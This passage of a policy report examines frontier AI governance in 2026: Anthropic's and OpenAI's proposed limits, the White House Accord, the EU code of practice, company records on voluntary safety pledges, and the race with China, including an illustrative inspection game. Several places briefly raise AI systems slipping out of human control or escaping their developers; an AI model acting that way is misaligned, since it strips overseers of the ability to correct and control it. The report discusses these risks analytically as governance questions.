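The effect is small because research continues during the wait. Suppose a company finishes a new model in March but isn't allowed to use it for research until May. Its researchers can keep using the previous autumn's model, which is only slightly worse. The company loses the newest model's added benefit for two months each time, and it develops only a few such models before reaching superintelligence.

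These figures depend on a forecast that could be badly wrong, and they cover only one of the five principles. A regulator that used its power to block training could cause a much longer delay. But the waiting period alone probably would not provide the year or two that Amodei said would make the difference.

Anthropic's own wait is also between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 90-day wait it wants Congress to impose. A reasonable explanation is that a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind competitors that did not. Anthropic will therefore accept the full wait only if the law applies it to everyone.

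### What does Amodei want from China?

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and deny the technology to adversaries. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and he hoped that the whole world eventually would. One standard was to reject repression that relies on AI, so China could hardly join without changing how it is governed. Amodei's 2026 essays do not propose a treaty with China that would cap or inspect frontier AI in both countries.

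In September he added direct coordination with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". According to NDTV Profit, he worried most that such a government might sign an agreement and secretly ignore it. In the November essay he restated the third step as "international coordination with China on AI safety", pursued while "holding the line on export controls". He also applauded the White House for agreeing with Beijing on the incident channel.

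Anthropic has long supported export controls. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap with the United States. In a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage".

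Amodei now supports three bills to tighten the controls, according to Mowshowitz. One of them, the MATCH Act, would stop China buying most of the chipmaking machines it can still get from the Dutch company ASML and others, and give American allies eight months to comply. In early December Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

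Amodei would accept an American law without waiting for China, because he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He wants China to cooperate on safety in ways that others can verify, but would not ease chip restrictions in return.

The Chinese government has little reason to like these terms. Hot Air reported that Chinese state media called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", and the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese negotiators may also ask for looser chip controls before they accept inspectors.

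Rivals can agree to limits even while one restricts the other's access to technology. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while it and its allies kept an embargo on selling advanced technology to Soviet buyers. But both governments expected those treaties to limit a rival that was roughly their equal. A country that expects to catch up may be reluctant to accept a limit that comes with a permanent shortage of chips.

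### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay argues that even perfectly aligned AI could slip out of human control if it became too much smarter than the people supervising it. It proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

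Their second principle was that a developer should have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI finds it harder to tell this as its models become more capable.

To find out when a model had reached a threshold, Altman and Brockman would rely on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

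perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives each correct word. Lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely words. If it gives each one half, its perplexity is 2.

Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick. It is a single number, it tends to fall smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, and a model cannot easily predict text worse than it is able to unless its developer trains it to. The two men called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI will publish its perplexity results over time, although competitors could learn from them.

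Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for an agreement. The result depends on the text used in the test and on how a developer divides words into pieces, so two laboratories' figures are hard to compare. It also doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore use further training to make a model much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged both problems when he presented the idea, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

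Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes an essay in which two authors propose that the laboratories agree on limits among themselves, with no particular role for governments. They do not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They write that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but do not suggest how society would do so or how its answer would bind a company.

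In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Although the proposal omits governments, OpenAI may still support regulation. In September it asked for mandatory national rules on the most capable developers and for governments to develop the standards. Together, its requests could amount to domestic law for current dangers and an agreement among companies for future ones. But a private agreement would offer the least protection against the most serious dangers, and it might also run into the antitrust problem that Amodei wants governments to solve.

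OpenAI's condition for accepting further limits is fairly clearly that laboratories share common standards, so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman wrote that in September the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it, and invited every other frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

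Both companies want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they pass certain levels, and neither wants development to stop. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability, Diario TI reported. The companies differ mainly on who decides. Amodei wants a public agency with legal powers to do so, while Altman and Brockman leave it to an agreement that the laboratories have yet to make.

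### What have the other developers accepted?

Few chief executives have gone as far as Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in conditionally supporting a pause. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whhe would support one if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. He added that a somewhat slower pace would help society adapt. His answer was easy to give, because one company's refusal would release him from it, but a treaty is designed to meet that condition. Google has not published a detailed legal proposal comparable to Anthropic's.

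In 2023 Microsoft called for licensing of the most capable models. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a plan for "humanist superintelligence", which would work within limits and serve people. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control. This promise, like Altman's preference for never building an uncontrollable superintelligence, would be a strong limit if someone outside the company could decide when it applied.

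Meta has opposed binding rules more openly than any other large American developer. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that parts of the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law they were meant to explain. That month Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, but he did not propose any limits from outside the company.

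Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause in training. In 2025 his company, xAI, agreed to follow the safety chapter of the European code. It declined the rest because it considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

Nvidia trains some models of its own, but it matters mainly because governments could enforce a limit on training by controlling or tracking its chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls on China a failure. That August the company published a statement against building "kill switches" or backdoors into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That security concern is legitimate, and Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling chips with as few restrictions as possible. According to Hindustan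 Times, Huang did little to ease worries about diverted chips when he testified to Congress on 1 December 2026.

A treaty on computing power would probably need Nvidia to report where its most powerful chips go. Some methods of tracking chips don't require a switch that can turn them off. For example, a chip could confirm roughly where it is by exchanging timed signals with servers at known locations. Nvidia has been more willing to offer customers optional location software than to accept a requirement.

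### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the six companies. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

Amodei wrote that the signatories had endorsed steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. An auditor who visits a company and reads its records could find problems that the public would never hear about. A board committee makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them of a danger. Both measures are improvements at a company that has neither.

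The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but a court could not punish a company under the accord for dismissing its auditor. A company that deceived the public about its controls might violate consumer protection or securities law, which covers false statements generally. The accord also sets no level of danger at which training must stop.

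It creates no obligation to other countries. All six companies are American, and the president signed it as an alternative to international regulation, a week after rejecting global control of AI. Amodei treats it as a starting point. Under his principles, the law would govern its weakest points, which are the choice of auditor and the consequence of a bad audit.

### The European code

American developers have accepted stronger duties in Europe than they have at home. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks) in the European market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

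The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Companies must study the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They must protect the model's weights, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

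Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This covers part of what Amodei's fifth principle would. The large difference is that each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", although the AI Office can challenge the result.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $70 billion, 3% would be $2.1 billion.

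By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, along with about twenty smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories did not include Nvidia or any leading Chinese developer. Meta must still follow the AI Act when it offers a model in Europe, but it has to prove compliance another way.

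Google signed the code with open reluctance. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the law and the code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Google presumably signed because access to the European market outweighed these concerns and the code offered a clearer way to comply with the law.

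Several American companies already submit to a foreign regulator, the EU, and they did so without any promise that China would follow. But their duty depends on doing business in Europe. A developer could avoid most of the rules by keeping a model out of the European market, and the rules may not cover a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. The EU also cannot directly stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, though it can penalize the company's business in Europe.

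### Who has accepted what?

The table covers duties that companies have accepted or said they would accept. Proposals that have not become law are marked "support". All seven companies must obey the AI Act for any model they offer in Europe, whether or not they signed the code.

| Company | Duty accepted or supported | Domestic or international | Conditional on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the European code; supports a law with testing, embedded evaluators, a 60 to 90 day wait and power to stop training | EU law and a US law; with China, only coordination on safety | The US law must cover every frontier company; agreement with China must be verifiable and leave export controls in place |
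| OpenAI | Signed the European code; supports mandatory national rules and shared limits on capability | EU law and a US law; the capability limits would be an agreement among laboratories | Other laboratories must follow comparable standards |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed the European code; Hassabis said he would probably support a pause | EU law; the pause would be international | Every other company and country must join the pause |
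| Microsoft | Signed the European code; supported licences in 2023 and promises to stop any system that might escape control | EU law and national licences; the promise is voluntary | Microsoft decides for itself when its promise applies |
| Meta | Signed the White House Accord; refused the European code | Domestic and voluntary | Nothing stated beyond the accord |
| xAI | Signed the accord and the safety chapter of the European code | Voluntary at home, EU law abroad | Rejects the code's other chapters |
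| Nvidia | Signed the accord; opposes mandatory switches in chips and has criticised export controls | Domestic and voluntary | Nothing stated beyond the accord |

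## Have the voluntary promises been kept?

Frontier developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so some of those promises can now be compared with what the companies did. Most of the companies eventually published the documents they had promised. They have been much less reliable about promises to stop, and several have lobbied against bills that would have turned similar promises into legal duties.

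### What did the companies promise?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, and help outsiders report security flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, report what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents.

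The White House commitments had no deadline, and nobody had the job of monitoring them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at the Seoul summit in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set the levels of risk above which the company would not develop or deploy a model. But the companies wrote that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

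Companies had already been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

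### How did they score?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits which employees can reach its model weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

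The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is too high to fit its other results.) The best results, on marking AI-generated content, are somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks.

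Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because companies had to publish something by a fixed date. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, although xAI's was a draft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also judged the contents. It found that only six companies had met every part of the commitment by the deadline, while four had partly complied and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

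A company can publish a safety framework that promises little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is hard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so difficulty cannot explain all of the shortfall. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who would decide.

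The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering general safety practices as well as promises. The table shows these grades beside the scores for the White House commitments.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety practices, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
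| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind in 2026) | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not graded |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F |

The two columns measure different things, so Anthropic's 80% in one and C+ in the other do not mean that it became less careful. Roughly the same companies come first in both. Sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, the reviewers were still asking Zhipu and Mistral to publish a full safety framework.

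Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute behind the index campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the promises that followed it.

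All these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. In the White House study, a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero. The Future of Life Institute's scores could be too high, because it could not verify most company claims and had to assume that official reports were true. The scores also cannot show whether a promise changed what a company did. The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored higher than later signatories, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

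### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This was one of the strongest promises any frontier developer had made, and other companies and several legislatures borrowed from the approach.

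On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic now promises to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, some with outside review. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors.

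Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both statements.

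Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company also had competitors. Its defenders reply that the promise was never as firm as it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff, writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The staff member concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

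Other developers have made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the published policies, which still require safeguards.

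If each company's restraint depends on its rivals, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. A law covering every developer would remove that excuse, at least within one country. Anthropic does not really dispute this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several forms of AI governance, also found that competition steadily erodes voluntary commitments.

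Companies can also do more than they promise. Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, and OpenAI paused much of its own training in September. Both acted voluntarily, with no legal duty to stop, so they can resume when they choose.

Newer promises have had problems too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, but they have given slightly less, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in thezvi. He thinks the companies found that their trade secrets made full access expensive and awkward.

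### What happens when legislators write a bill?

Since 2023 the heads of most frontier developers have said that AI needs regulation. Their companies' record on actual bills is mixed.

In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The company said it had been sharing what it had learned from deploying such models safely. The distinction was reasonable, but it would have moved most of the legal burden from OpenAI to its customers.

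The next large fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including narrower powers for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes him as siding with the technology companies.

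Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that mostly required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it because it would make official what the leading companies already did and stop them from cutting back on transparency to compete. According to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), OpenAI warned that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a Californian environmental law that critics blame for the state's housing shortage. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with the European code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, in place of separate state rules. Newsom signed the bill that September.

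SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework they publish under the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and suggests that a company may keep one document for the law and another "for real". The second document may be more ambitious, but California cannot fine the company for breaking it.

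Parts of the industry also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI rules to a budget bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the most aggressive supporters of a ban, and that much of the industry followed them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei had campaigned against the ban because Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange.

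The industry now spends heavily on elections as well. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

Opposing one bill proves little about whether a company sincerely wants regulation, because the bill may be badly written. Opposing it in favor of an alternative that does not yet exist is stronger evidence that the company doesn't. When OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of SB 1047, Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, and it still hasn't passed one. OpenAI's September 2026 request for mandatory national rules was a real change, but its lobbying on the next federal bill will be better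 evidence of what it wants. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft of a federal law caused particular disappointment because the company had the best record of supporting regulation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the draft in Congress, after Politico had obtained it.

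Under the draft, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the results and give independent evaluators access. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

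The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused anything like $1 billion in damage. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, officials would therefore have to convince a judge that something far worse was "imminent".

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including Californian ones. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so the argument was largely about whether this law was strong. Mowshowitz thought it plainly wasn't, and in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* he accused the company of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to trade away important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. He suspected that Anthropic was more afraid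 of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. The draft gave regulators much less power to write rules and to order an emergency shutdown. Bullock thought this might be because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse both powers. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models for almost three weeks in June.

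David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the draft's low threshold for a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Wiener said that the draft did not protect the public enough. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports both criticisms and Anthropic's promise, two days after the leak, to revise the text.

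Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, made that promise. He said the language on state laws would change, and that the company would look again at the risk thresholds and at ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic had shown it would settle for too little.

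Six weeks later, Amodei's November essay contradicted the draft on its main points. He wanted to let states go further in most areas and to let officials stop a model even when no disaster looked imminent. Perhaps the criticism changed his mind, or he had always wanted more than his lobbyists thought Congress would pass. Anthropic's next legislative text should show which explanation is right.

### Would an international promise last longer?

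A voluntary international pledge would probably produce reports on time, then weaken when a signatory believed a rival was pulling ahead. That is roughly what happened after Seoul, in an industry where companies can at least see each other's products and published policies. Anthropic announced that it was abandoning its pause and listed the change in a changelog, so critics could object at once.

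A broken international limit might leave no such trail. A government that let a laboratory exceed an agreed training limit would have strong reason to hide it, and the laboratory could use the model internally for months. It is also hard for outsiders to observe how well companies protect model weights, the area where companies had the least public evidence to show in 2024. Clauses about competitors would also become more dangerous, because American and Chinese companies would often have to guess what each other's unreleased models could do. A company could abandon its promise on suspicion alone, even if its competitor was keeping its own.

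Most of this record, however, concerns promises with no penalty, so it is weaker evidence of how developers would behave under a treaty that governments enforced through domestic law. Companies often obey laws that are expensive to follow, including some they lobbied against. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on the most capable models only since August 2026, too recently to provide much evidence. The argument over Anthropic's draft is probably a better guide to how developers would act while governments wrote the treaty and the laws to carry it out. They would try to narrow the definition of the danger that lets officials act, choose and pay the inspectors themselves, and limit who can order a model stopped.

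## Do the reasons for refusing binding duties hold up?

Governments and companies give four main reasons for refusing binding limits on AI. They say a rival would take the lead, nobody could check compliance, an international body would be slow or fall under the wrong influence, and rules would protect today's biggest companies. Each is a reasonable objection to some possible agreement. The first two are connected, because a rival that could not cheat secretly would gain much less by trying.

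### Would a rival take the lead?

Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President J.D. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). His worry is easy to defend, since a law passed in Washington does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. And if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and a country that had held back might never catch up.

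Dario Amodei argues that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He thinks that even if nothing went wrong, China could use its lead to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he questions what the lead consists of, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and power stations. He also finds that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that advanced AI might escape human control and then assuming it would obey whichever state built it. An overwhelming American lead could also make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, tempting it to move first against Taiwan or American interests.

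These are good objections to the claim about drones, because somebody has to manufacture them. They are weaker for cyberattacks, where a better model may be most of what an attacker needs.

The race argument works best against limits that only one country adopts. A treaty would bind China as well, so its opponents have to argue that China would cheat, that it would never sign, or that racing is better for the United States anyway.

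### A game with two states

The author made up the numbers in this game only to illustrate the problem. Two states each choose whether to restrain frontier AI or race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If one secretly races while the other restrains, the racing state gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Without inspectors, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Now suppose that inspectors detect cheating with probability p, early enough for the other state to start racing again. Both then get 2. The average payoff from cheating is:

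2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

Restraint has a payoff of 3, so it holds when p, the chance that inspectors catch a violation, is at least 0.5. Inspectors therefore do not have to catch every violation, but the minimum chance changes a great deal with the payoffs.

| Change to the game | Average payoff from cheating | Detection needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 2p | At least 0.5 |
| Undetected cheating is worth 7 | 7 − 5p | At least 0.8 |
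| Mutual racing is worth 0 | 4 − 4p | At least 0.25 |
| Mutual restraint is worth less than 2 to the trailing state | 4 − 2p for that state | No level is enough |

Someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage will value cheating at something like 7 and demand excellent inspectors, while someone who expects a race to end in catastrophe will value racing at near 0 and can accept weaker ones. But if racing is worth 0 and being cheated is worth 1, a state that discovers cheating does better to tolerate it than to resume racing, and the cheat may guess this. The lower figure of 0.25 therefore works only if the threat to resume racing is believable.

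False alarms also make agreement harder. If they wreck an honest agreement one time in five, restraint is worth 2.8 on average, and p has to reach 0.6.

When Donald Trump talks about growth bigger than the industrial revolution, he implies that the United States gains more from racing than from mutual restraint. If he believes that, better inspection would not persuade him to accept an agreement, because he would not want one even if China complied fully.

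### How large is the American lead?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work.

The smaller figure rests mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that compares the release dates of models of similar ability and finds an average gap of about seven months. The larger one draws on the think tank IFP, which bases its estimate on computing power. The top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model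 on the outputs of a better one.

ChinaTalk's writer thinks followers can also gain by buying last year's training data cheaply, reading about techniques that already work, or stealing secrets.

Both figures are uncertain. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the writer would add about two months to the estimated lead. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and American companies have become better at blocking it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that China would be only three to six months behind even if the United States had five times as much computing power.

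If ChinaTalk is roughly right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than people assume. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change. However, as the writer acknowledges, delaying releases would not slow research inside the American laboratories.

Limiting computing power would slow American laboratories and reduce their lead. IFP's figure of a sixteenfold advantage in computing power amounts to four doublings, each accounting for a little over three months of that lead. By this rough arithmetic, laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months. This estimate assumes that past trends continue, which they may not if AI takes over much of the research.

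ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China, which seems right for modest rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar case about proposals such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, which cost very little compared with training. It is much less clear that the United States could act alone to take the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead would not cover that delay if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Even if they slowed, they could first spend several months catching up with what American companies had already released.

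Trump said "we are leading China by a lot" in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. If he believes this, he can be more cautious than his speeches suggest.

### Chip controls as leverage

Amodei wants to hold China back with export controls. These widen the American lead, and he argues that a wider lead lets American companies spend more time on safety.

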